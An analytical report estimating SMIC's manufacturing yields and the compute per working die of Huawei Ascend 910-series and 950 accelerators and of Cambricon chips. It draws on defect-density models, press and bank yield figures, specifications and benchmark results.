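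Ai and colleagues simulated a random misalignment of each mask of up to about 4 nm at three standard deviations. The average gap between neighbouring holes stayed at about 34 nm, but the spread of the gaps, also at three standard deviations, increased from about 4.6 to 7.5 nm. The spread matters more than the average because a large die has billions of features, and one gap that closes up can cause a short circuit. Variation in the focus and dose of the exposures accounted for more than 80% of the variation in hole size, and multi-patterning introduces this variation again with every mask. The simulation was not calibrated to SMIC's factory, so its results show how the errors arise but not how large they are on N+2 or N+3.

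SMIC's machines are also less accurate than those its competitors can buy. According to heise, ASML is not allowed to sell China DUV machines that align layers to better than 1.5 nm, although alignment to better than 1 nm is now possible.

SMIC appears to form the lines in its tightest metal layers from the sidewalls of printed ridges. This avoids some alignment errors because neighbouring lines come from the same exposure, but small differences between the films and etches can still make some lines wider than others. Ahmad and Wagner measured widths alternating between about 21.5 and 24 nm in the lowest metal layer of N+3. Narrower wires have more resistance and carry signals more slowly.

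Such variation causes parametric yield loss if the manufacturer rejects the slow or power-hungry dies. If it sells them in a lower speed grade or sets a lower speed for the whole product, the variation lowers the FLOP/s per working die rather than the yield. The evidence on SMIC's variation is mixed. Ahmad and Wagner found that two of the three types of processor core in the Kirin 9030, made on N+3, could not hold their rated top speeds, and attributed this to heat, power or stability limits. But Patel and colleagues judged from posts on Chinese forums that phones with N+2 chips differed little from one another. In contrast, phones with a Qualcomm chip from a poorly yielding Samsung process differed by more than 10%.

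Extra steps also lengthen the cycle time, the time a wafer spends in the fab. This reduces the number of wafers, though it doesn't directly change the compute on each one. Patel and colleagues estimated that an immersion machine could expose about 165 wafer layers an hour and that SMIC's 7nm process had about 60 such layers, or 2.75 finished wafers per machine-hour. Six more exposures per wafer would cut that to 2.5. A longer cycle also slows improvement in yield, since engineers have to wait longer to see whether a change has worked. TSMC gave better yield and shorter cycle time as its reasons for replacing immersion layers with EUV on N6.

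### TSMC's 7nm process without EUV

TSMC's N7, made entirely with DUV machines, is the main reason not to blame DUV alone for a low yield at SMIC. N7's defect density fell faster than that of any earlier TSMC process, according to WikiChip. When TSMC introduced EUV for a few layers on N7+, the yield was similar to N7's. Cutress suggests that EUV may have contributed to N5's slightly lower defect density, because one EUV step replaced four DUV steps.

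N+2 is about as hard to print as TSMC's N7. Its tightest metal pitch is about 40 nm, based on Ahmad and Wagner's comparison with N+3, and WikiChip gives the same figure for N7. If SMIC's yield on N+2 is much lower than TSMC's was on N7, the gap probably comes mostly from differences in experience, process control and equipment. For example, TrendForce reports that export restrictions disrupted SMIC's supply of equipment parts and reduced its output. These problems could ease over time, even without EUV.

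The comparison is less reassuring for N+3, which appears to use quadruple patterning at a metal pitch of 32.5 nm. SMIC can limit the effect of edge placement errors by designing the circuits and the process together, according to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*. But TSMC has never run a high-volume process that prints such fine metal without EUV, so N7's good record is weak evidence of how far N+3's yield can rise.

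### Selling dies with faulty cores

The models so far assume that one defect ruins a die. But an AI accelerator has many identical cores, so a manufacturer can switch off a faulty core and still sell the die. The 910B die, which appears to have 25 cores, is well suited to this.

To see how much disabling defective cores can help, take the 910B die at 0.26 defects per square centimetre and suppose, for illustration, that its 25 cores occupy half its area. A defect in the other half, which holds shared circuits, still ruins the die.

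- If all 25 cores must work, the yield is 18%.
- If the product needs only 24, the yield is 33%.
- If it needs only 23, the yield is 40%.
- However many cores Huawei is willing to lose, the yield can't exceed 42%, because 58% of the dies have a defect in the shared half.

Requiring only 23 working cores reduces each die's computing power by 8% but more than doubles the number of usable dies, so the wafer's total compute roughly doubles. The actual gain depends on how much of the die the cores occupy and on whether the shared circuits have spares, as memory blocks often do.

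Selling dies with some failed cores also makes it harder to infer defect density from yield. A yield of 40% implies 0.14 defects per square centimetre if every die must be perfect, but 0.26 in this example if two cores may fail. Assuming that every die counted in a reported yield is perfect can therefore underestimate SMIC's defect density. This matters less for compute per wafer, provided the yield counts all saleable dies and the FLOP/s figure counts only enabled cores.

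### Two small dies instead of one large one

Splitting a large die in two reduces the silicon that each defect wastes, but only if the manufacturer tests the halves before joining them. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, a 333 mm² die yields 42%. The chance that two untested dies both work is 0.42 × 0.42, or 18%, the same as the yield of one 666 mm² die. If the manufacturer discards the bad dies and pairs the good ones, a wafer of 333 mm² dies would supply about 36 working pairs, compared with 14 working dies of 666 mm².

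The Ascend 910C already pairs two dies, and with the 950 Huawei made each die smaller. The table compares the two die sizes at the same 0.26 defects per square centimetre, using the Poisson model and assuming no faulty dies are salvaged.

| Die area | Gross dies | Yield | Working dies | Working silicon per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 666 mm² (910C) | 80 | 18% | 14 | 94 cm² |
| 480 mm² (950, higher estimate) | 117 | 29% | 34 | 161 cm² |
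| 400 mm² (950, lower estimate) | 143 | 35% | 50 | 202 cm² |

The smaller dies give 1.7 to 2.1 times as much working silicon per wafer. Nearly all the gain comes from yield, with a little from less waste at the wafer's edge. Before packaging losses, a wafer would supply about seven 910Cs, or 17 to 25 Ascend 950s, although each 950 has much less silicon.

The advantage of smaller dies shrinks if defects cluster or become rarer. With the negative binomial model at α = 2, fitted to the same Kirin yield, 400 mm² dies give 1.7 times as much working silicon as 666 mm² dies, instead of 2.1 times. At TSMC's 0.09 defects per square centimetre, the Poisson model gives a ratio of only 1.4. This helps explain why Nvidia can use dies close to the maximum size while Huawei has moved away from them.

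N+3 may also have more defects than N+2, which would offset some of the gain. A wafer of 400 mm² dies on N+3 would still have more working silicon than a wafer of 910C dies on N+2 unless N+3's defect density reached about 0.45, roughly 70% above the 0.26 assumed for N+2.

Two smaller dies that work as one processor need circuits to send data between them. These circuits take up area, use power, and are slower than wires within a die. If they occupied a tenth of each 400 mm² die, the gain in useful silicon would fall from 2.1 to 1.9 times.

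Packaging losses are harder to model. A single-die chip's overall yield is the product of the yields at each stage, but *Chiplet Actuary* warns that simple multiplication does not work for multi-die chips because their manufacturing is more complex. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80% for the 910B and 910C. The 950's packaging yield could fall to about 40% before it cancelled out the 2.1-fold gain in working silicon, so smaller dies would still have an advantage even with fairly heavy packaging losses.

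Huawei may lose some of the yield gain in later chips. Epoch AI notes that the planned Ascend 970 should have four times the performance of the 950, while the process it will probably use, N+4, should increase transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the performance increase would have to come from larger dies, which would lower the yield again, or from more dies in each package.

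## What press reports, analysts and officials say about SMIC's yields

Journalists, a Washington think tank and investment banks have given yields from 20% to 70% for large dies supposedly made on SMIC's N+2 process. The range is wide partly because they count different things, and the 70% figure almost certainly describes dies that TSMC made. There are fewer figures for N+3, the process used to make the Ascend 950, and the evidence for them is weaker.

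### The dispute over the 910-series die

Press reports in September 2024 put the yield of the Ascend 910C at 20% and that of the 910B at 50%, according to Tsai and Li in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the 910C's yield had reached nearly 40%, that Huawei was aiming for 60%, and that the Ascend production line had become profitable for the first time.

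The 2024 figures seem inconsistent because a 910C contains two 910B dies, so both products should have the same die yield. They could both be correct if the 910C figure covers the whole package. If half the dies worked and Huawei paired them without testing, both dies would work in 25% of packages, and a packaging yield of 80% would reduce that to 20%. The 50% figure may instead be for dies made by TSMC, whose early N7 process would have yielded about 55% on this die.

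Within weeks of the Financial Times report, Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS wrote in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that industry sources considered the 40% figure wrong and put the yield at 20%. One source had told him that about 16 of the 80 910B dies on a wafer were fully functional, with no defects that hurt performance. An unknown number of the others worked at reduced performance, and CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted these too.

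That explanation is numerically plausible. In the earlier example of a 25-core die, 18% of dies had every core working and 40% had at least 23, so yields of 20% and 40% could describe the same wafer. If Huawei sells the degraded dies, the wafer provides almost twice as much compute as the fully working 20% alone. But CSIS reports that Huawei's customers have little demand for degraded dies, which favours the lower figure.

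TSMC's dies could also explain the gap, since Huawei was still building accelerators from its stock of them in 2025. If half the dies came from TSMC at a yield of 55% and half from SMIC at 20%, the average yield would be about 38%. The 40% might instead be the yield of finished 910Cs. If a quarter of packages fail, as CSIS's sources say, a 40% yield after packaging means a die yield of 53%, about what TSMC's N7 would achieve. We can't tell from the arithmetic which explanation is right.

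The reported profit doesn't settle what the yield was either. At the $9,000 that Chan and colleagues assume for a domestic N+2 wafer, the two 910B dies in a 910C cost about $1,125 at a 20% yield and $560 at 40%. They put the 910C's market price at $10,000, so doubling the yield would save less than 6% of the price. Higher sales or cheaper memory could have made the line profitable just as easily.

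CSIS's 20% yield figure for the 910B is consistent with its figure of 50–70% for SMIC's phone processors. If 20% of 910B dies work, the Poisson and negative binomial models predict that 64–72% of Kirin 9020 dies will work, which overlaps the upper part of that range. A 910B yield of 40% would imply 80–83% for the Kirin, which is above the range. The agreement only modestly supports the 20% figure, because the same people may have supplied both numbers.

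For comparison, CSIS also reports that about 41.5% of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when Nvidia moved its AI processors to TSMC's 7nm process in 2020. For the 826 mm² die of the A100, Nvidia's accelerator of that year, this implies 0.11 defects per square centimetre, close to TSMC's figure of 0.09 for N7. Huawei's 60% target would require 0.08 if it counted only defect-free dies. SMIC would then have to beat TSMC's early N7 results, so the target makes more sense if it includes dies with some cores switched off.

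### Bank estimates for 2025

In May 2025, Mizuho Securities estimated that the 910C's yield was about 30%, according to TechNode, which took the figure from another news site. Mizuho treated SMIC as the manufacturer and blamed the low yield on DUV lithography. TechNode doesn't explain the basis for the estimate, which is halfway between the figures given by the two sides of the earlier dispute.

Morgan Stanley also used a 30% yield for the 910B in 2025, and forecast a rise to 70% by 2027. Zafar took these figures from part of a Morgan Stanley report that someone had posted on social media, and an error was introduced along the way. The same article gives SMIC's expected 2025 revenue from these chips as RMB58.5 million, which would buy fewer than 1,200 910Bs at the article's own price of RMB50,000 each. The yield may have been copied correctly, but it is hard to give it much weight.

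The 2027 forecast looks optimistic, whatever its source. A 70% yield on a 666 mm² die implies 0.05 defects per square centimetre, about 40% below TSMC's early N7 level. SMIC might reach that yield by selling many partly disabled dies.

### Morgan Stanley's 70% for the 910B and 910C

In April 2026, Morgan Stanley published the most detailed set of yields available. The table shows the assumptions that Chan and colleagues used to estimate the cost of some Chinese accelerators and Nvidia's A100. The last column gives the Poisson defect density that each yield implies.

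| Chip | Die area | Yield | Wafer price | Import markup | Implied defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 826 mm² | 70% | $11,000 | 30% | 0.04 |
| Ascend 910B and 910C | 666 mm² | 70% | $11,000 | 20% | 0.05 |
| Cambricon MLU590 | 750 mm² | 70% | $11,000 | 20% | 0.05 |
| Cambricon MLU580 | 650 mm² | 45% | $9,000 | none | 0.12 |
| Ascend 950PR | 480 mm² | 30% | $12,000 | none | 0.25 |
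| Cambricon MLU690 | 650 mm² | 25% | $12,000 | none | 0.21 |

If the 70% is a SMIC yield, it would mean that SMIC more than doubled its yield in about a year and made the 910B with less than half the defect density of the MLU580, a die of nearly the same size that Cambricon has moved to a domestic fab. Chan and colleagues themselves write that SMIC's yields on large dies remain low.

The cost figures for the 910B and 910C suggest TSMC production, since both chips have the same wafer price, packaging price and yield as the A100, which TSMC makes. Their import markup also suggests this. Among the Chinese chips in the full table, those with a markup have yields of 55–80%, and those without one have yields of 25–45%. The 70% yield is also fairly close to the 80% implied by the number of dies Huawei bought from TSMC.

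Even for TSMC, 70% is too high to be a defect-free yield on dies this large. The definition of yield matters a great deal. In 2020, 41.5% of A100 dies were free of defects, whereas Morgan Stanley assumes in its table that 70% are usable. TSMC's improvements since 2020 probably explain some of the difference, but Nvidia can also sell many imperfect dies because, according to CSIS, its chips have spare parts to absorb defects.

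The yields for domestically made chips look like general assumptions rather than measurements of each chip. Chan and colleagues use a 45% yield for the MLU580 and for two other chips without the markup, whose dies measure 700 and 750 mm². At the MLU580's implied defect density, a 750 mm² die should yield about 40%. The 45% therefore seems to be the bank's general estimate for large dies on SMIC's older 7nm-class processes, accurate to perhaps ten percentage points.

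### Cambricon's dies

Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon's largest dies had a yield of about 20%. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, the rest fall short of the target specification because they have a defect or miss their frequency or voltage. Some of those might still be usable in lesser products. This definition of yield resembles CSIS's count of fully functional dies. For dies of 650 to 750 mm², a 20% yield implies 0.21 to 0.25 defects per cm², similar to the 0.24 implied by SMIC's 20% yield on the 910B.

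It is unclear which dies Bloomberg's sources meant. Tom's Hardware says SMIC makes both the Siyuan 590 and 690 (Cambricon's Chinese names for the MLU590 and MLU690) on its N+2 process. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) says the same of the 590 and dates its volume production to the third quarter of 2024. Chan and colleagues, however, assign the 590 a TSMC-like yield and an import markup, and say that Cambricon began shifting production to SMIC only in 2025.

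If Bloomberg's 20% yield refers to the 690, it is close to Morgan Stanley's 25% for the same chip. The 690 was still in testing at the time, according to TrendForce, and yields usually improve after that stage. Morgan Stanley also gives the 690 the same wafer price as the 950PR, which suggests that the bank expects Cambricon to use N+3. In that case, neither figure is much evidence about N+2 yields. The MLU580, at 650 mm² and a 45% yield, is the better comparison for the 910-series die.

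### N+3 and the Ascend 950

TrendForce estimated in December 2025 that yields on N+3 and N+4 were around 20%, and that N+2 was more stable and had higher yields. It did not specify a chip or die size. The estimate is at least partly a forecast, because SMIC was not making chips in volume on N+4. The 20% figure can't apply to a phone processor made on N+3 in 2026. If only 20% of 140 mm² dies had worked, the models would predict a yield of 1–5% for a 400 mm² die, and Huawei could hardly have put the Ascend 950PR into mass production. A 20% yield is possible for dies of 400 to 480 mm², and would imply 0.34 to 0.40 defects per square centimetre.

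Other reports about SMIC's "5nm" process are too weak to use. PhoneArena's *China's SMIC may have used older lithography gear* repeats an analyst's claim of a 20% yield for a process supposedly used for Huawei's Kirin X90 laptop chip, but Wccftech reports that the X90 uses SMIC's 7nm process. Wccftech also repeats a tipster's claim of a 60–70% yield, but a second tipster, citing a source in China, said that figure was made up. A press report copied to the forum SemiWiki gives a yield of about 30%. None of these figures comes with a die size.

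Chan and colleagues give a yield of 30% for the 950PR, the only published yield for an Ascend chip on N+3. For the 480 mm² die they assume, this implies 0.25 defects per square centimetre, about twice the density implied for the MLU580 on N+2. The difference is plausible because N+3 is newer and uses more multi-patterning. If the die is 400 mm², the same defect density would give a yield of 37%.

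The risk of a much lower yield is greater on N+3 than on N+2. Tom's Hardware, discussing TechInsights' analysis of N+3, notes that transistors tend to degrade gradually as manufacturing errors grow, whereas the yield of the metal wiring can drop sharply once misalignment exceeds a limit. Huawei's smaller die reduces but does not eliminate this risk.

As of early December 2026, no newer N+3 yield figure for a named chip from a traceable source appears to be public. The 950PR has been in production for most of the year since the estimates above, which has probably helped SMIC's engineers find and remove sources of defects.

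### Packaging losses

About 75% of 910Cs survived packaging in early 2025, according to CSIS's industry sources. Epoch AI assumes 80% in its production model. No comparable figure for the Ascend 950 appears to be public.

Packaging losses compound die losses. A wafer with 80 gross dies and a 20% die yield supplies 16 good dies, enough for eight 910Cs at two dies each. If a quarter of the packages fail, six working 910Cs remain, containing 12 of the original 80 dies. With the same packaging losses and a 40% die yield, the wafer would supply 12 working 910Cs. This calculation assumes that the plant tests dies before pairing them. If the die yield already included packaging failures, the calculation would count them twice.

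A 910C with 128 GB needs eight 16 GB stacks of HBM, so at a packaging yield of 75%, each working chip takes almost 11 stacks. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues calculated that China's 13 million stacks were enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, which doesn't allow for such losses. At a 75% packaging yield, the same stacks would supply about 1.2 million. As long as memory is scarcer than logic dies, improving packaging yield would raise Huawei's output more than the same proportional improvement in die yield.

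### How far to trust the figures

The table lists the main reported yields in date order. The defect densities are calculated with the Poisson model, assuming that each figure is a die yield.

| Date | Chip | Yield | Basis | Implied defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 910C; 910B | 20%; 50% | press reports, via Tsai and Li | 0.24; 0.10 |
| February 2025 | 910C | nearly 40% | Financial Times, two anonymous people | 0.14 |
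| Early 2025 | 910B | 20% | CSIS, anonymous industry sources | 0.24 |
| May 2025 | 910C | about 30% | Mizuho, via TechNode | 0.18 |
| 2025 | 910B | 30% | Morgan Stanley, via Zafar | 0.18 |
| December 2025 | Cambricon's largest dies | about 20% | Bloomberg, via Tom's Hardware | 0.21–0.25 |
| December 2025 | N+3, no chip named | about 20% | TrendForce estimate | unknown |
| April 2026 | MLU580 | 45% | Chan and colleagues, cost model | 0.12 |
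| April 2026 | 950PR | 30% | Chan and colleagues, cost model | 0.25 |

The table has more rows than independent observations. CSIS's count of 16 good dies comes from one person, though other industry sources backed the 20% figure. The September 2024 figures appeared in several outlets that may have relied on the same original report. The two banks' 30% estimates for 2025 could be a compromise between existing figures. That leaves perhaps four separate lines of evidence: the Financial Times, CSIS, Bloomberg and Morgan Stanley's industry checks in 2026.

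Most of these sources also have an interest in how high SMIC's yields appear to be. Huawei is trying to win Chinese customers from Nvidia, so people close to the company benefit from reports of rising yields and profits, although those reports may also encourage tighter export controls. CSIS favours strict controls, and a low yield supports its view that they have worked, while its prediction that yields will improve supports the case for better enforcement. US officials have an interest in showing that controls work, but CSIS's government sources told it how many dies TSMC had made for Huawei, not SMIC's yield.

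Morgan Stanley recommends Cambricon's shares and discloses that it does, or seeks to do, business with companies it covers. Its forecast that yields will improve steadily through 2026 helps to justify that recommendation, so the forecast deserves some scepticism. Its statement that current yields limit Cambricon's shipments is more credible because it weakens the case for buying the shares.

The 2025 figures are also all somewhat out of date. CSIS blamed the low yield partly on a shortage of inspection and measurement tools. It reported that SMIC had obtained more equipment from other Chinese fabs in early 2025, and expected this to raise yields well above 20%. But TrendForce wrote in December 2025 that SMIC's move to Chinese-made tools and components was making its production lines less stable.

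### Low, middle and high yields

The ranges below are for production in 2026. They count every die that Huawei can use, including any with cores switched off.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910-series die on N+2 (666 mm²) | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Implied defects per cm² | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Ascend 950 die on N+3 (400–480 mm²) | 20% | 35% | 55% |
| Implied defects per cm² | 0.34–0.40 | 0.22–0.26 | 0.12–0.15 |
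| Packaging yield, both chips | 75% | 80% | 90% |

The low yield estimate for the 910-series die applies if CSIS was right and SMIC has made no progress since. The high estimate is Morgan Stanley's figure for the similar-sized MLU580, which would put SMIC close to Nvidia's early yields at TSMC. The middle estimate of 30% implies that 73–78% of Kirin 9020 dies work. That is a little above CSIS's range for phone chips in early 2025, so the middle estimate already includes some improvement. A 70% yield is reasonable for TSMC's dies but not for SMIC's.

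The range for the 950 is based on less evidence. The low value assumes that TrendForce's 20% refers to an accelerator-sized die. The middle value is slightly above Morgan Stanley's 30%, to allow for a possibly smaller die and several more months of production. The high value assumes that N+3 has nearly caught up with the best case for N+2, which is possible but would be quick for a process that SMIC introduced at the end of 2025.

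The low value for packaging yield is CSIS's figure for the 910C, the middle one is Epoch AI's assumption, and the high one allows for improvement with experience. Applying these values to the 950 is a guess. The 950PR version probably uses memory that sits farther from the compute dies than HBM does, which may make assembly easier. But Huawei still has to join two compute dies and what appear to be separate input/output dies in one package.

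## What specifications and benchmarks say about compute per working die

A working Ascend 910C die peaks at about 376 TFLOP/s in dense FP16. A die from the newer 950 reaches roughly half to two-thirds of that, but also supports FP8 and FP4. The speed users get in practice is less certain, since the 910C's results in published tests range from 60% to 90% of an H100's.

### Peak speeds by number format

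Huawei's own figures give the 910C's peak compute only indirectly. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei executive Xu (2025) gave up to 300 PFLOP/s for a system of 384 chips, or 781 TFLOP/s each. Patel and colleagues describe this as dense BF16, a 16-bit format that runs at the same speed as FP16. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, by Huawei engineers and their partners (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports throughput both per chip and per unit of peak compute. Dividing the first by the second gives a peak of 1,504 trillion operations per second per chip in INT8 (eight-bit integers). FP16 runs at half that rate, or 752 TFLOP/s. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) also gives 752 for the 910C, and 376 for the single-die 910B. The commonly quoted 800 is therefore about 6% too high.

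Xu also announced that the 950PR and the 950DT, a version with faster memory, would both reach 1 PFLOP/s at FP8 and 2 PFLOP/s at FP4. Huawei's later white paper on the 950's architecture lists grades with 36, 32 and 28 cores across the two dies. Only the 36-core grade, available in the 950DT, reaches the announced speeds. The table gives dense peak speeds in TFLOP/s (trillions of integer operations per second for INT8).

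| Chip | Logic dies | FP16 per package | 8-bit per package | FP4 per package | FP16 per die | 8-bit per die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 1 | 376 | 752 (INT8) | none | 376 | 752 |
| Ascend 910C | 2 | 752 | 1,504 (INT8) | none | 376 | 752 |
| Ascend 950PR or DT, 28 cores | 2 | 425 | 804 | 1,561 | 213 | 402 |
| Ascend 950PR or DT, 32 cores | 2 | 486 | 919 | 1,784 | 243 | 460 |
| Ascend 950DT, 36 cores | 2 | 547 | 1,034 | 2,007 | 274 | 517 |
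| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 989 | 1,979 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 1,125 | 2,250 |

The 950's figures are slightly high because they include the output of its vector units, which handle simpler element-by-element work, as well as its matrix units. The H100's figure of 989 TFLOP/s covers matrix units only. Halving the number length from FP16 to FP8 doubles the speed of the 950's matrix units but appears to leave the vector contribution unchanged. Subtracting the FP16 figure from the FP8 figure therefore gives the matrix units' FP16 speed, which is 379, 433 and 487 TFLOP/s for the three grades. By this measure, a 950 provides 0.38 to 0.49 H100-equivalents, or 0.19 to 0.25 per die, compared with 0.38 per die for the 910C.

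The lower grades are common enough to affect estimates of compute per die. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* gives 1.56 PFLOP/s at FP4 for the first 950PR card, the Atlas 350, and that speed matches the 28-core grade. Shan and Patel explain that only some dies and memory stacks meet the full specification, so Huawei sorts both into grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker compute. The 910B also comes in several grades, and *AscendFHE* (2026) gives just 295 TFLOP/s for one of them, the 910B3. A yield that counts partly disabled dies as usable should therefore be combined with the average speed across grades, not the speed of the best grade. For the 950, the 32-core grade is a reasonable middle value.

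Cambricon's 590 and 690 appear to have no reliable public specifications by number format, but their compute can be roughly estimated from die area. At dense FP16, Nvidia's A100 delivers 0.38 TFLOP/s per square millimetre and the 910B delivers 0.56, both on 7nm-class processes. At those rates, the 590's 750 mm² die would deliver about 280 to 420 TFLOP/s, and each of the 690's two 650 mm² dies about 250 to 370. These estimates are placeholders, and a denser process could raise the 690's figure.

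### Why the 950 is slower than the 910C at FP16

The 950 has less compute silicon and fewer cores than the 910C. Zuo and colleagues count 24 matrix cores on each 910C die, or 48 per package, compared with at most 36 in a 950. Each 950 core is also about 14% slower, at 13.5 TFLOP/s instead of 15.7, perhaps because of a lower clock speed. Together, these differences make the 950 package's FP16 matrix speed 35% lower than the 910C's.

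Total compute silicon fell by 28–40%, depending on which estimate of the 950's die area is right, so FP16 speed per square millimetre barely changed. N+3 fits about 22% more transistors into the same area than N+2, but Huawei seems to have used the extra transistors for things other than FP16 speed. Xu said the 950 devotes more of its compute to vector processing and supports a second programming style, SIMT, which Nvidia's software also uses. Epoch AI notes that supporting SIMT takes up die area.

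Shorter formats let the same data paths carry more numbers at once. According to *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), each processing element in an Ascend matrix unit takes in 256 bits at a time, enough for 64 FP4 numbers. The same 256 bits would hold 32 eight-bit numbers or 16 FP16 numbers, which matches the doubling in Huawei's specifications.

The 950 is not faster than the 910C at eight bits either, since the 910C performs 1,504 trillion INT8 operations per second. The 950's FP8 format covers a wider range of values than INT8, so developers can use it with less conversion work. The 950 has a higher peak than the 910C only in FP4.

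Export-control rules use a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. The 910C scores about 12,000 and the 950 about 8,000, using either the 950's announced FP8 or FP4 speed. McGuire suggests in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that this decline could mean SMIC is struggling to make advanced chips, and that TSMC made most or all of the 910-series dies. But Huawei would also have lost peak speed by choosing smaller dies to improve yield, so the decline is weak evidence of how low the yield is.

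### How format and sparsity change comparisons with Nvidia

The 36-core 950DT is about half as fast as an H100 at FP8. Its FP4 speed slightly exceeds the H100's FP8 speed, and the H100 has no FP4 mode, so a seller could fairly claim that the two chips match on work that tolerates four-bit numbers. The 950DT lags Nvidia's newer chips by more at FP4 than at FP16. The B300 is about 4.6 times as fast as the 950DT at FP16 and 6.7 times as fast at FP4, where Nvidia gave it extra capacity.

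A comparison should therefore use a format that both chips support and that suits the work. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from FP8 for the 950 and from FP16 for the 910C, which doesn't support FP8. Using INT8 for the 910C would give the same 0.76 H100-equivalents, because the 910C and the H100 both double their speed at eight bits.

Comparisons with Nvidia chips often mistakenly use the sparse rates Nvidia advertises, which assume that two of every four weights in the model are zero and are double the dense rates. At FP16, the sparse rates are 624 TFLOP/s for the A100 and 1,979 for the H100, and the dense rates are 312 and 989. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses the dense rates to calculate how efficiently chips train models. A 910B is 20% faster on paper than an A100 at its dense rate, but looks 40% slower against the A100's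 sparse rate. The H100's 1,979 is especially easy to misuse because it is also the chip's dense FP8 rate.

### Tests of the 910C

In the best-known test, DeepSeek found that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100 at inference (running a trained model). The figure is usually cited without the test setup, so the model, the number format and even the version of the H100 are unclear. The version matters because the H100 also comes as a PCIe card, and *AscendFHE* gives that card's dense FP16 peak as only 756 TFLOP/s.

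In DeepSeek's test, a 910C did 60% of an H100's work. Blablová and Rahman multiply the H100's peak of 989 TFLOP/s by 60% to get 593 TFLOP/s, or 79% of the 910C's peak. This probably overstates the 910C's performance, because they also report that an H100 sustains only 700–750 TFLOP/s on large matrix multiplications. Sixty percent of that is 420–450 TFLOP/s, less than 60% of the 910C's peak. The test is more useful for comparing the two chips. Since a 910C has 76% of an H100's peak, each FLOP/s of peak performance delivered about 79% as much work as on an H100.

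Zuo and colleagues report much better results. They ran DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 256 of the 910Cs in a CloudMatrix 384 system, after converting it to INT8 with little loss of accuracy. They measured two stages of inference:

- In prefill, the chips read the prompt. Each 910C processed 5,655 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 6,288 for an H100 running the open-source software SGLang.
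- In decode, the chips write the answer one token at a time. Each 910C produced 1,943 tokens a second, compared with 2,172 for the H100.

By these figures, a 910C does about 90% of an H100's work, or 18% more work per rated FLOP/s. But Huawei tuned its software closely for this model and took the H100 results from other people's publications. The decode tests also used different batch sizes, 96 requests per chip for Huawei and 128 for the H100. The result is best read as what a 910C can do when experts tune its software.

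Tests of single operations suggest that the hardware itself is sound. A 910C die reached 77–83% of its peak on INT8 matrix multiplication. It reached 65% on the main attention calculation, almost the same as the 67% for Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market.

### Training large models on Ascend

Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) measures training efficiency as the share of a chip's peak compute used for calculations the model strictly needs. In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei reports an MFU of 30.0% when training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips, up from 18.9% in an earlier setup on 4,000 chips. Most of the improvement came from software, such as overlapping communication with calculation. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a 35% relative gain in MFU for a smaller model from similar software changes.

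Nvidia's chips also fall far short of their peaks in training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% on Nvidia's B300, or 18% with restarts included. This does not show that Ascend is more efficient, because the models differ and the counting methods apparently do too. *Beam Model Technical Report* counts six operations per active parameter per token. By that rule, Huawei's 1.46 million tokens a second on a model with 39 billion active parameters comes to about 57 TFLOP/s per chip, or 15% of the 910B's peak of 376. Huawei probably counted attention operations as well, and may have used a slower grade of the chip.

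According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

### Tests of the 950

In October 2026 Shan and Patel independently tested a 28-core 950PR. They timed how long each core took to reach the same memory addresses and found two groups of cores that match the two dies. The timings also fit 56 vector cores, two for each matrix core. These results confirm the layout in Huawei's documents.

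DeepSeek has published tests of the 950DT against Nvidia's B200. *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, gives values that a columnist read off DeepSeek's charts. The 950DT's FP8 peak in the comparison is 804 TFLOP/s, which suggests the 28-core grade. That peak is 18% of the B200's, but the 950DT processed about 37% as many tokens in prefill. In decode, with both chips on the same configuration, the 950DT produced 93% of the B200's output with eight simultaneous users per chip, 47% with 64 and 36% with 256.

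The B200 evidently left much of its compute idle. With few users, neither chip has enough work to fill its arithmetic units, so the faster chip has little advantage. Commercial services need many users per chip to keep costs down, so the 93% figure matters little in practice.

Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, reports the Chinese developer's claim that M4 reaches 1,589 tokens a second per 950DT, equal to rival models on Nvidia's GB300. This claim is harder to use because the models differ, so the comparison may reflect M4's efficiency more than the chip's performance.

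### Memory, software and power

Decode depends heavily on memory bandwidth, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly as it generates text. The 950DT's memory supplies 4 TB/s, compared with 3.3 TB/s for the H100 and 1.6 TB/s for the 950PR. The 950DT has half the H100's compute but about 20% more bandwidth, so FLOP/s alone understate its value for decode. The 950PR uses the same compute die but is much less suitable for decode, and Huawei sells it mainly for prefill. Two wafers with identical compute can therefore differ in usefulness depending on which memory Huawei can obtain.

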